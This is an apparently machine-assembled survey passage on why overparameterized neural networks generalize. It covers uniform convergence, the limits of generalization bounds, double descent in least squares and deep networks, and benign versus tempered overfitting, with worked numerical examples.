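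Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two classes that lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as they increased the training set to 65,536 points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training data.

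PAC-Bayes bounds on the trained classifier also fail in these examples. Deleting the noise weights from the linear classifier leaves a small model with a good guarantee, but uniform convergence cannot extend that guarantee to the original classifier. The argument applies only to bounds on the gap in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay.

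Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the trained model and then account for the difference. For a trained model h and a substitute Q, the expected generalization gap of h is the sum of three averages:

- the true error of h minus the true error of Q;
- the true error of Q minus its training error;
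- the training error of Q minus the training error of h.

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle one. A good substitute fits the training data less closely so that it depends less on the data's details.

In one of their examples, inputs are strings of 100 random bits and the label depends on whether most of the bits are ones. The classifier is wrong only on copies of its training inputs with every bit flipped. Its true error is practically zero, but uniform convergence fails because a training set made of those flipped copies is as likely as the real one. The substitute replaces the first k bits of each training input with random bits, which spreads the few mistakes over many strings. With 50,000 examples, replacing 20 bits gives a bound of 71 percent on the original classifier's generalization gap, and replacing 25 bits gives about 2 percent.

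Negrea and colleagues also found a substitute for minimum-norm linear regression: the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. In both examples, they knew enough about the problem to specify what information the substitute should leave out. They did not construct a substitute for a deep network trained on photographs, so their defense shows that uniform convergence can still be part of an explanation, but it does not explain why such networks generalize.

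### No bound is tight for every problem

Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested more than a dozen published bounds and found none that was close to the true error for every network they tried. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that better mathematics could not have solved this problem. Their first theorem concerns bounds that depend only on the training set, the trained model and the class of models it comes from.

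Suppose a class can produce every two-way labeling of d points, and the training set covers n of them. In one situation, the training method always returns the same model h, and h happens to be the correct rule, so its error is zero. In another, the method picks at random among all models that fit the training set and happens to return h. This time h is right on only about half of the unseen points, for an error of (d − n)/(2d). The training set, model and class are identical in both situations, so the bound has the same value. In at least one of them it must therefore be off by

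(d − n) / (4d)

or more. When the training set covers half the points, that is 12.5 percentage points. The failure is not confined to a few contrived cases, since it affects roughly half of the combinations of training method and labeling that the theorem considers.

Knowing the training method would distinguish these two situations, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that it does not always make a tight bound possible. If a method learns some rules well from too few examples to learn them all, no bound on its error can be tight for every problem. In one of their examples, there are 11 possible labels, and each rule is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates modulo 11. Two different rules agree on only 1/11 of inputs, so a learned rule has an error of either zero or about 91 percent. For a natural family of training methods, no estimate comes within 45 percentage points of the true error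 more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for choosing between the two values at random.

The theorems do not rule out a tight bound for a particular network on a particular dataset. They imply that a bound meant to be tight for overparameterized networks in general must add an assumption about the data or the training method. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the first theorem covers and whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere. Testing on held-out data avoids the problem because those data provide new evidence.

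### Did generalization need rethinking?

Wilson thinks the alarm over random labels was unnecessary: "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." On this view, people had overlooked that a model can avoid overfitting through a soft preference for some solutions over others, without ruling any out. Such a model fits simple data in a simple way and uses its extra flexibility only when the data require it.

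Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x and 1,024 if it is on x¹⁰. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the smallest penalty is a straight line, however many higher powers are available. A polynomial of degree 150 with this kind of penalty gave reasonable fits to both simple and complicated curves, and it fitted pure noise perfectly. In another test, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as unpenalized ones of degree 2 and 15 for every curve and sample size tried.

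A Gaussian process, a kernel method that assigns probabilities to functions, reproduced the results of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. It fitted every training label even when some were random, and its accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of random labels rose. Its marginal likelihood, the probability it assigned to the training labels before seeing them, also fell. Because the marginal likelihood corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound, the bound got worse too. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can fit noise and still generalize, as Zhang and colleagues also found in their kernel experiments.

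Wilson also cites non-vacuous compression bounds for language models with up to billions of parameters. Researchers had to adapt the theory because neighboring tokens are not independent and the usual loss has no upper limit. Some of the bounds become tighter as models grow. But Wilson notes that many language models are not overparameterized. The bounds are therefore stronger evidence that the method works at scale than that networks trained on scarce data generalize.

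PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds existed long before 2016, and they give different values for true and random labels. But Dziugaite and Roy were the first to compute a useful one for a modern overparameterized network, and they say the random-label experiments prompted their work.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the way newer accounts of generalization appeal to simplicity. Classical theory has a theorem connecting a model class's low capacity to good generalization. The theorem does not require the individual models to be simple, so a short list of very complicated models gets the same guarantee as a short list of simple ones. The newer accounts call an individual model simple because it has a small norm or a short description, and then treat a preference for such models as an instance of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual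 models, and they argue that the newer accounts rely on the word "simple" instead.

One argument is that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it. One file format can store network A in fewer bits than network B, while another format does the opposite. Counting parameters has the same weakness. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but its VC dimension is infinite.

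A compression bound gives a guarantee for a single model, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that it is tight only if the models that fit the data also have short descriptions in the chosen format. Lotfi and colleagues justify assuming this by pointing to the large amount of structure in real datasets. The bound itself does not establish that the data have this structure, so it has to be assumed.

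### What a bound computed after training explains

Suppose a network stored in a 1 kB file misclassifies 2 percent of 50,000 training images. The countable-hypothesis bound limits its true error to 26 percent. The bound requires independent examples and a file format chosen in advance, but it does not assume that the world is simple. Under these conditions, it is enough to prove that this network generalizes, and the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues does not affect the proof.

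The bound is valid even when the format is unreasonable. A format could give half of the total weight to an arbitrary classifier picked without looking at any data. The second term of that classifier's bound would be only 0.006, but the classifier would get about 90 percent of the training images wrong, so the guarantee would be worthless. Short descriptions help only when a network with a short description also fits the data. The bound takes as given that such a network exists, which depends on the images, the labels and the format, and that training finds it, which depends on the training method.

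Proving that a network generalizes is thus different from explaining why it does. Held-out data gave Dziugaite and Roy a much better limit on the error than their bound did, 3 percent instead of 16 or more, but did not explain why the error was low. A bound adds to what held-out data provide if it identifies a property that is enough for good generalization and that changes as the error does. Compressibility meets this standard better than the norms do, because it separates true from random labels and, in the results Wilson cites, improves with network size. Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks should be more compressible.

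Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, tie the guarantee to the features a network learns. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the generalization gap for a fully connected network is

√((1/n) Σₗ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) · rₗ₋₁)

Here dₗ is the number of units in layer l, and rₗ₋₁ is the effective dimension of the features entering it, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. For one layer with 512 inputs and 512 units, and 50,000 training examples, the expression is 3.2 if the features vary in all 512 directions and 0.32 if they vary in only five. In the paper's experiments, the complexity measure fell as networks grew, and most layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension near zero.

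The general theorem also depends on how the features vary over new cases, which nobody can observe directly. A version that uses only the training data requires the training features to reveal the same important directions as new data would. Li and Xu leave open whether ordinary properties of learned features guarantee this.

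## The error peak where parameters match examples

In many experiments, test error falls, rises, and then falls again as a model grows, a pattern called double descent. The first fall and rise form the textbook U-shaped curve. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can first fit every training example. A model that can only just fit its data may therefore do worse than both a smaller and a larger one.

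### Early sightings

Vallet, Cailton and Refregier reported such a peak in 1989, in linear classifiers that computed their weights directly from the training set. In 1991 Yann LeCun and colleagues analyzed how extra examples can raise the error of linear regression. Wilson cites the physicist Manfred Opper's work from the 1990s as evidence that double descent is hardly a modern discovery about deep learning.

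*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020; first circulated in 2017) reports the peak in a teacher–student setup. The teacher had 15 inputs and 30 hidden ReLUs, and its outputs contained as much noise as signal. The students had between 1 and 16,326 hidden units and trained on 300 examples. Training changed only the output weights, so each student had one adjustable parameter per hidden unit.

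Overtraining, the rise in test error between the best stopping point and the end of a long run, was worst near 300 hidden units. With early stopping, the largest student did best, although it had 544 times as many hidden units as the teacher. With long training, the best student had only about 60 hidden units. Error fell again beyond the peak, but with this much noise it never got as low as before the peak.

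Belkin and colleagues named double descent in a paper posted in 2018 and published in a journal in 2019. They found it in linear regression on random features, two-layer networks and collections of decision trees, using several image datasets and one speech dataset. They claimed a general pattern in which error follows the classical U-shaped curve below the interpolation threshold and falls again above it.

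### Peaks in model size, training time and sample size

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the peak in modern networks. In one experiment, they trained versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers, at different widths up to the standard one. They gave 15 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained each network for 4,000 epochs. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak where training error approached zero, and fell again.

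The peak appeared even without added label noise on CIFAR-100 and in transformers that translated German into English or English into French. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, test error only leveled off near the threshold. Adding label noise, examples or data augmentation makes a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak toward larger networks.

To locate the peak, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as

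EMC(T) = max{ n : average training error of T on n examples ≤ ε }

"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective model complexity (EMC) as the largest number of training examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, which is set to 0.1 in practice. The paper hypothesizes that making a model more complex reduces test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may increase it when the two are about equal. It acknowledges that "well below" and "well above" have no precise definition yet. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot locate the peak in test error because they ignore the true labels and the training procedure, and changing either can move the peak.

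Longer training raises the effective model complexity (EMC), so a single large network can cross the threshold during one run. A wide ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise first improved, then got worse as it came close to fitting all its training data, then improved again. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit its training data, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve, so stopping early was best. The smallest networks improved throughout. With 10 percent noise, test error was sometimes lower at the end of training than at the first minimum, so stopping at the first rise would sometimes have reduced accuracy. None of the runs without added noise showed a peak in test error during training.

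More data can also raise the error. Extra examples lower the curve of test error against model size, but they move its peak toward larger models. A network well past the peak for a small dataset may therefore be at the peak for a larger one. For some sizes of translation transformer, test loss was higher after training on 18,000 samples than on 4,000. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects canceled over a range of model sizes, so four times as much data brought no improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues found no case in which more data hurt if training stopped at the best moment.

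### Why least squares has a peak

In linear regression, the height of the peak can be calculated. Suppose there are n examples, each with p independent features of mean zero and variance 1. Each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance s², and the squares of the true weights add up to r². The number of parameters per example is g = p/n. Least squares has one solution below the threshold, g = 1, and many above it. Above the threshold, the model uses the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent reaches when the weights start at zero.

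Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the squared error for large n and p. Leaving out the noise in the new label itself, which no model can predict, it is

s²g/(1 − g) for g < 1

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g > 1

The terms with s² come from fitting noise. The term with r² is signal that the model fails to learn. With r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, the formula gives:

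| Parameters per example (g) | Examples, if there are 500 features | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 556 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 455 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. For g between 0.8 and 1.33, the fitted model is worse than that.

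A model with one feature and one training example shows why noise does so much damage at the threshold. The example's feature value is 0.1, and its label is too high by 0.5. To fit the label, the weight has to be too high by 0.5/0.1 = 5, which adds 25 to the squared error on new cases. Adding either data or parameters greatly reduces this error. With a second example, whose feature value is 1 and whose label has no noise, least squares can no longer fit both labels exactly, and the weight is off by only about 0.05. With a second feature of value 1 instead, the minimum-norm solution fits the noise mostly through that larger feature. The two weights are off by about 0.05 and 0.5, which adds about 0.25 to the squared error instead of 25.

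With many features, the same thing happens along each direction in feature space. Advani and colleagues show that noise does most harm along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. Below the threshold, the smallest variance along any direction in a large random sample is (1 − √g)², relative to an average of 1. That is 0.086 at g = 0.5, 0.003 at g = 0.9 and zero at g = 1. Above the threshold, the inputs don't vary at all along some directions, and gradient descent never changes the weights along them. The smallest variance among the other directions grows again, to 0.17 at g = 2 and 4.7 at g = 10, so noise does less harm.

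The model misses the signal in the directions without variance. The n training inputs span only n of the p directions, so on average they capture a share n/p, or 1/g, of the squared length of the true weights and miss the remaining r²(1 − 1/g).

The table, read from bottom to top, shows how the error of a model with 500 features changes as one collects more data. The error rises from 0.75 with 250 examples to 2.59 with 455. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this version of double descent, in which the number of features is fixed and the sample grows.

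The relevant number of parameters is the number of directions in which the features actually vary. In *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025), random projections of the inputs produced a clear peak where the number of features equaled the number of examples, but simple linear recurrent networks produced no peak. The influence of earlier inputs fades so quickly in these networks that their features vary in only a few directions, however many features there are.

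### When the larger model wins

In the table, the error does not get as low in the second descent as in the first. The second descent reaches its lowest error, 0.75, at g = 2, which is three times the error at g = 0.5. This is because the formula keeps the total signal fixed and spreads it over whatever features the model has. Even a model with few features includes every feature that carries signal, so adding more only makes the true weights harder to find.

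Real models with few features usually do miss something. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 2,000 equally useful features, with r² and s² as before, and a model uses only some of the features. The signal in the unused ones then acts as extra noise during training and adds to the error on new cases. By the same formula, the error is:

| Features used | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.75 |
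| 900 | 7.75 |
| 1,100 | 7.50 |
| 1,500 | 1.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 |

Now the largest model has the lowest error, and no model below the threshold does better than predicting zero. If the most useful features came first, the error could also dip before the peak.

Hastie and colleagues prove that the lowest error can lie above the threshold when small models miss enough of the signal, although in that case the error rises again if the model keeps growing. In another of their examples, every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables. Each added feature helps to estimate those variables, so the error can keep falling however large the model gets. They consider this example the closest match to the behavior of neural networks. But all these models use features that are fixed in advance, whereas a neural network normally learns its own.

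### Noise, regularization and averaging

Near the threshold, the error is almost proportional to the noise. Quadrupling s² from 0.25 to 1 raises the error at g = 1.1 from 2.59 to 10.09. In deep networks, label noise likewise turned the plateau on CIFAR-10 into a peak, and *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that noise makes the peak higher and moves it to larger models. Nakkiran and colleagues think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the data and what the model can represent, and that label noise is one way to create it. The missing features in the example above had the same effect.

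Weight decay of the right strength removes the peak from the linear model. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that, with independent Gaussian features of equal variance, more data never increases the expected error if the penalty is chosen well. For p features, the best penalty on the sum of squared weights is

λ = ps²/r²

when the loss is the sum of squared errors. For 500 features and the values in the table this is 125, however many examples there are. With that penalty, the expected error is the average over training sets of

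Σᵢ s²/(γᵢ² + λ)

Here γᵢ² measures the total spread of the training inputs along direction i. The λ in the denominator limits the error from each of the 500 directions to at most 0.25/125 = 0.002, so the total can't exceed 1, the error of always predicting zero. Without λ, a direction with almost no spread could add a very large error. An extra example cannot reduce the spread in any of the ordered directions, so it cannot raise this sum.

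A formula from Advani and colleagues gives errors of 0.18, 0.35, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.92 under the best penalty for the five ratios in the first table. With this penalty, the error no longer peaks, and adding examples always reduces it. The penalty helps most near the threshold, where it cuts the error from 2.59 to 0.43, and hardly matters at g = 10.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for model size. If a model receives its inputs through a random projection and is trained with the best penalty, a larger projection never increases the expected error. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. With little or no weight decay, the error peaked as width increased, but with the best weight decay for each width, it mostly fell. No single weight decay strength was best for all widths, so one fixed setting may not remove the peak.

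The guarantee can fail even in linear regression. In a counterexample with two features, 98 percent of examples involve only a clean feature and have the label 1. The rest involve only a noisy feature and have the label 20 or −20 at random. Even with the best penalty for each sample size, the expected error rises from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. A single λ sets the penalty for both features, although the noisy one needs a strong penalty and the clean one a weak penalty.

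Early stopping works in much the same way. Directions with little variance are the slowest to learn, so a short run leaves out much of the noise that would enter through them. In one comparison by Advani and colleagues, early stopping gave an error within 3 percent of that from the best weight decay, provided the initial weights were small. Most of the peaks in *Deep Double Descent* also disappear if training stops at the best moment. The exception was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, which kept a peak.

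*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such training practices may explain why double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models and vision transformers improve with size. The paper uses double descent as an example of a phenomenon with little direct practical relevance, but credits research on it with leading to useful methods and a reassessment of basic ideas about generalization.

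Combining several models also reduces the peak. In the 2019 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues let five ResNets vote on each image, which helped most near the threshold. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) examined convolutional networks trained on completely random labels. Near the threshold, averaging the predicted probabilities of several networks gave a much lower test loss than using a single network. Random labels contain no pattern for a network to miss, so much of this peak must come from relying on one arbitrary fit. These experiments were fairly small, with eight sampling runs for each network width.

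### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that several of the classical examples of double descent do not contradict the U-shaped curve. They reran three of Belkin and colleagues' experiments on 10,000 MNIST images and found that how parameters were added changed along the horizontal axis.

Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average label in each. The horizontal axis of the original graph first showed the number of leaves in one tree and then, once that tree could grow no further, the number of full-sized trees averaged together. Test error fell or followed a U as the leaves increased, and only fell as the trees increased. Joining the two curves produced double descent. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching from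 leaves to trees earlier. The same was true of the original boosting experiment, which added small trees one after another to correct earlier errors and then also switched to averaging.

In linear regression, the switch is less obvious. With n training examples, each feature up to the nth adds a weight to fit. Beyond n, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to ordinary least squares on the n principal components of the training inputs, which are combinations of the features. Extra features improve those combinations, but the number of fitted weights stays at n. Curth and colleagues varied the number of components and the number of features separately. Error fell and then rose as they added components, but fell steadily as they added features with the number of components fixed. By alternating between the two, they could create several peaks in error, even in models that never fitted all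 their training data.

They then replaced the parameter count with a measure of how strongly predictions depend on individual training labels. All three methods predict with a weighted sum of the n training labels, Σᵢ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. The effective number of parameters on a set of m inputs is

p_eff = (n/m) Σⱼ ‖s(xⱼ)‖²

where ‖s(xⱼ)‖² is the sum of the squared weights for input j. A method that averages the k nearest labels gives each a weight of 1/k, so it has n/k effective parameters. An interpolating linear model has n on its training inputs, because it simply returns each input's own label. On new inputs the number can be quite different. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number on new inputs, the U-shaped curves came back.

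For the least-squares model with 1,000 examples, the noise terms in the error formula imply an effective number of parameters on new inputs of 1,000 at g = 0.5, 10,000 at g = 1.1, 1,000 at g = 2 and 111 at g = 10. By this measure, a model with 10,000 weights is simpler than one with 500. But the measure covers only sensitivity to noise. The models at g = 0.5 and g = 2 have the same effective number, yet their errors are 0.25 and 0.75 because the larger model misses half the signal. The fall in the effective number describes how the second descent happens, but the minimum-norm rule is still needed to explain why the number falls.

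The objection also suggests why earlier statisticians overlooked the second descent. They often measured error on the training inputs, with fresh noise in the labels. An interpolating model of any size predicts the original labels at those inputs, so making it larger cannot reduce this error.

Curth and colleagues did not resolve the case of deep networks. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) extended the measure of effective parameters to networks by treating each training step as a small linear update. A trained network's prediction is then approximately a weighted sum of training labels plus a term from the starting weights. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs. As the networks grew past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising when measured on training images but fell when measured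 on new ones.

This supports one part of the objection, that a wider network need not behave like a more complex model on new data. It does not show that widening a network switches between two separate ways of adding parameters, as the tree experiment did. The calculation also requires a squared loss and small training steps, and it probably takes too much computation to be practical for very large networks and datasets.

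*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also finds the error peak consistent with the bias–variance decomposition, since variance can rise and then fall. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, mathematicians can derive the error curve exactly for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but a complete theory is still missing.

The simple linear account does not fully explain results on image generators. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that error peaked as model size increased, both in a random-features model and in U-Nets, the convolutional networks that many diffusion models use. Variance peaked at the interpolation threshold, as in least squares. But bias started to rise before the threshold, where the least-squares formula gives zero bias, and in the largest models bias and variance contributed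 comparable amounts to the remaining error.

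## When fitting noise does little harm

According to the least-squares formula, a model with ten parameters per example gains little error from fitting noise but misses 90 percent of the signal. The formula assumes that every direction in feature space varies equally, so a model that spreads the noise thinly across directions also spreads the signal thinly. Real features usually vary more in some directions than in others. If a few strong directions carry the signal and a very large number of weak ones absorb the noise, a model can fit every label exactly and still predict almost as well as possible, which is called benign overfitting.

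### Where the noise goes

Suppose each input has 10 strong features with variance 1 and a million weak features with variance 0.00001. The labels depend only on the strong features, plus noise of variance s². A linear model fits 1,000 examples exactly, using the minimum-norm solution.

The squares of one example's weak features add up to about 10. The weak features of two different examples are almost perpendicular, with a dot product of about 0.01 in magnitude, so the model can adjust its prediction for one example while barely changing the others. To raise the prediction for one example by 1, the model adds a tenth of that example's weak features to its weights. This changes the prediction on a new input by about 0.01/10 = 0.001. The 1,000 corrections have random signs and mostly cancel, so together they add about 1,000 × 0.001² × s² = 0.001s² to the squared error.

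Some noise also enters the strong features. Estimating ten weights from 1,000 noisy labels adds about 10/1,000 = 0.01 times s², even if the model has no weak features. The total is 0.011 times s², of which exact fitting accounts for only 0.001 times s².

The model still learns the signal because a strong feature helps fit all 1,000 labels at once, which takes much less weight than fitting them one by one. The weak features affect the strong ones as weight decay of strength 10 would, so the model learns 1,000/(1,000 + 10), or 99 percent, of each strong feature's weight.

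### The theorem and its two effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when minimum-norm regression behaves like this. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal components. After setting aside the k strongest directions, one can measure how many remain in two ways:

r_k = (Σ λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

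The sums run over all i greater than k. If the remaining directions have equal variance, both effective ranks equal the number of those directions. Uneven variances lower them, and r_k is never larger than R_k. For one direction of variance 1 and ten of variance 0.1, r_k is 2 and R_k is about 3.6.

The split point k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant greater than 1. It separates the strong directions from a tail of weak ones that is long and even enough to absorb noise. If k* is below a certain fraction of n, the error from fitted noise is, up to constant factors,

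s² (k*/n + n/R_k*)

The first part of the error from noise is the usual error in estimating k* weights from n noisy labels. The second comes from spreading the noise in n labels over R directions. If k* is above a fixed fraction of n, the noise adds at least a constant multiple of s² to the error, however many examples there are.

In the example, r_k falls from 20 at k = 0 to 11 at k = 9, then jumps to a million at k = 10, so k* is 10 for any b up to 1,000. R is also a million, so the expression in brackets is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011.

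The theorem also bounds how much signal the model loses. If the squared true weights add up to 1, this bound is of order √(r₀/n), or 0.14 in the example, which is far too loose. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) gives a sharper bound, under which the model loses about (10/1,000)² = 0.0001 of the signal in the strong directions and all of the signal in the weak ones. The paper also drops the first theorem's assumption that the inputs' components along different directions are independent.

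### Too few weak directions, or too much variance in them

The noise does more harm if the same total variance is spread over fewer weak directions. The next table keeps the total at 10. Its last column uses a more exact formula for the error of kernel methods. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) takes this formula from earlier work.

| Weak directions | Variance of each | k/n + n/R, with k = 10 | Error from fitted noise, as a multiple of s² |
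|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 1,100 | 0.0091 | 0.92 | 9.1 |

With 1,100 weak directions, the model is close to the interpolation threshold, and the examples no longer have directions of their own. The simple expression is then far too low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because r₁₀ is only 1.1n, which is probably less than bn.

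The total variance of the weak directions can also be too large. If each of the million has variance 0.01, together they act like weight decay of strength 10,000, and the model learns only 9 percent of each strong weight. The noise still does almost no harm, but the model misses about 83 percent of the signal. Benign overfitting therefore requires r₀, the ratio of the total variance to the variance of the strongest direction, to be small relative to n.

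Few patterns of variance meet both requirements as data accumulate. Bartlett and colleagues show that with infinitely many directions whose fixed variances shrink like 1/i^α, overfitting is not benign for any α. It is benign for variances like 1/(i ln²(i + 1)), which shrink just fast enough to have a finite sum. Many more patterns work if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

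Even when fitting the noise is harmless, a positive penalty can lower the error further, as it does for some of the kernels Farné and colleagues studied. Tsigler and Bartlett show that a negative penalty can also help when there are few strong directions and little noise, because the weak directions already act as a penalty and the negative one cancels part of that effect.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

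Many of the theorems on benign overfitting let the number of input dimensions grow with the number of examples. In practice, the dimension is usually fixed: collecting more photographs does not add pixels to each one. Mallinar and colleagues therefore asked what happens to an interpolating method when the data source stays the same and the number of examples grows without limit. They distinguish three outcomes:

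- benign: the error approaches the lowest possible level;
- tempered: it settles at a higher level that is still better than guessing;
- catastrophic: it rises to the level of guessing or, in regression, without limit.

A simple tempered method copies the label of the nearest training example. If some fraction of binary training labels is flipped, the method mislabels about the same fraction of new inputs, because that is how often the nearest label is wrong. More data do not remove this error, since the nearest example gets closer but its label is just as likely to be wrong.

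For kernel methods, the error from fitted noise depends on how quickly the variances shrink. If they shrink like 1/i^α with α above 1, and the model fits the labels exactly, this error approaches (α − 1)s². It doesn't vanish because the effective rank r_k is about k/(α − 1) for these variances, so k* grows in proportion to n and k*/n never becomes small.

The Laplacian kernel has α = 1 + 1/d for data that vary in d dimensions, so fitted noise adds s²/d, which is all of the noise variance in one dimension and a tenth of it in ten. The Gaussian kernel's variances shrink much faster, and its overfitting is catastrophic. Any fixed positive weight decay makes overfitting benign for both kernels, but they then no longer fit the training data exactly.

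Mallinar and colleagues found tempered overfitting in neural networks trained until they fit every label. They trained a wide residual network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with different shares of the training labels flipped. As the training set grew, test error on correctly labeled images leveled off above zero, at a level that rose by about 10 percentage points for every 10 percent of labels flipped. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1, similar networks came close to benign behavior if training stopped early.

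Benign and tempered methods memorize the same amount of noise but differ in how much of it affects their predictions. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) measures this noise in bits. If a tenth of 1,000 binary labels are flipped at random, the noise amounts to about 469 bits, and every interpolating model stores all of it. A benign model's predictions on new inputs eventually show no trace of the noise, while a tempered model's always reflect a fixed share of it.

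### What theorists have proved for neural networks

*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) proves that overfitting in the same kind of network can be tempered or benign, depending on the input dimension. In its setup, the correct label is always +1, but a fraction p of the m training labels is flipped to −1. A two-layer ReLU network is trained until it fits every label, including the flipped ones. The theorems apply to networks whose weights have a small norm for a given margin, which long training favors.

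When the input is a single number, overfitting is tempered. Suppose an example whose label was flipped to −1 lies between two correct examples labeled +1. If the weights are at a local minimum of the norm, the network's output runs in a straight line from −1 at the flipped example to +1 at the next one, so it has the wrong sign for half the distance. More data shorten these gaps but add flipped examples in the same proportion, so the error stays proportional to p, the fraction of labels flipped.

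With inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, overfitting is benign if p is small, the norm is within a constant factor of the minimum, and d is larger than about m², ignoring logarithms. Almost all the inputs are then nearly perpendicular to one another. Using the network's constant terms to answer +1 everywhere and then correcting the few flipped examples takes smaller weights than learning each +1 separately, and the corrections barely affect new inputs. The constant terms are essential to this argument, because without them a network with two hidden units that fits even one flipped label is wrong at least half the time.

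Requiring the input dimension to grow with m², the square of the number of examples, is demanding. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each image would need about 2.5 billion input numbers instead of 3,072. But in experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, Kornowski and colleagues saw overfitting change gradually from tempered to benign as the dimension grew, well before it reached m². Changing the network's width from 50 to 3,000 units made little difference. When nearly half the labels were flipped, the error stayed well above zero in every dimension they tried.

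Other proofs of benign overfitting cover convolutional networks and data in well-separated clusters. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) states that almost all such results for neural networks require far more input dimensions than examples. It also describes results for lower dimensions, including a proof that overfitting is tempered in certain networks of threshold units. For minimum-norm networks with a single input, Joshi and colleagues found tempered overfitting for absolute error and catastrophic overfitting for squared error, which gives much more weight to rare large mistakes.

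Karhadkar and colleagues' own theorem applies to functions in general rather than to networks. They measure roughness by a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives. For a range of these norms in a fixed dimension, any function that fits noisy data nearly as smoothly as possible has an excess error that stays above zero, however many examples there are. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label must also be wrong in a small region around it. With n examples, each region takes up about 1/n of the space, but the number of wrong labels grows in proportion to n, so the total size of these regions does not shrink.

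### The price of fitting noise smoothly

To avoid that error in a fixed dimension, a function has to return to the right answer very close to each mislabeled training point. Its graph then has narrow spikes, which rarely affect a random new input but make the function sensitive to small, well-chosen changes in the input.

The linear example has a similar weakness. With s² = 0.25, the weights that fit the noise change a typical new prediction by only about 0.016. But those weights have a norm of 5, so moving an input by 0.2 in their direction, the worst case, changes the prediction by 1. That move is small compared with a typical input's length of 4.5.

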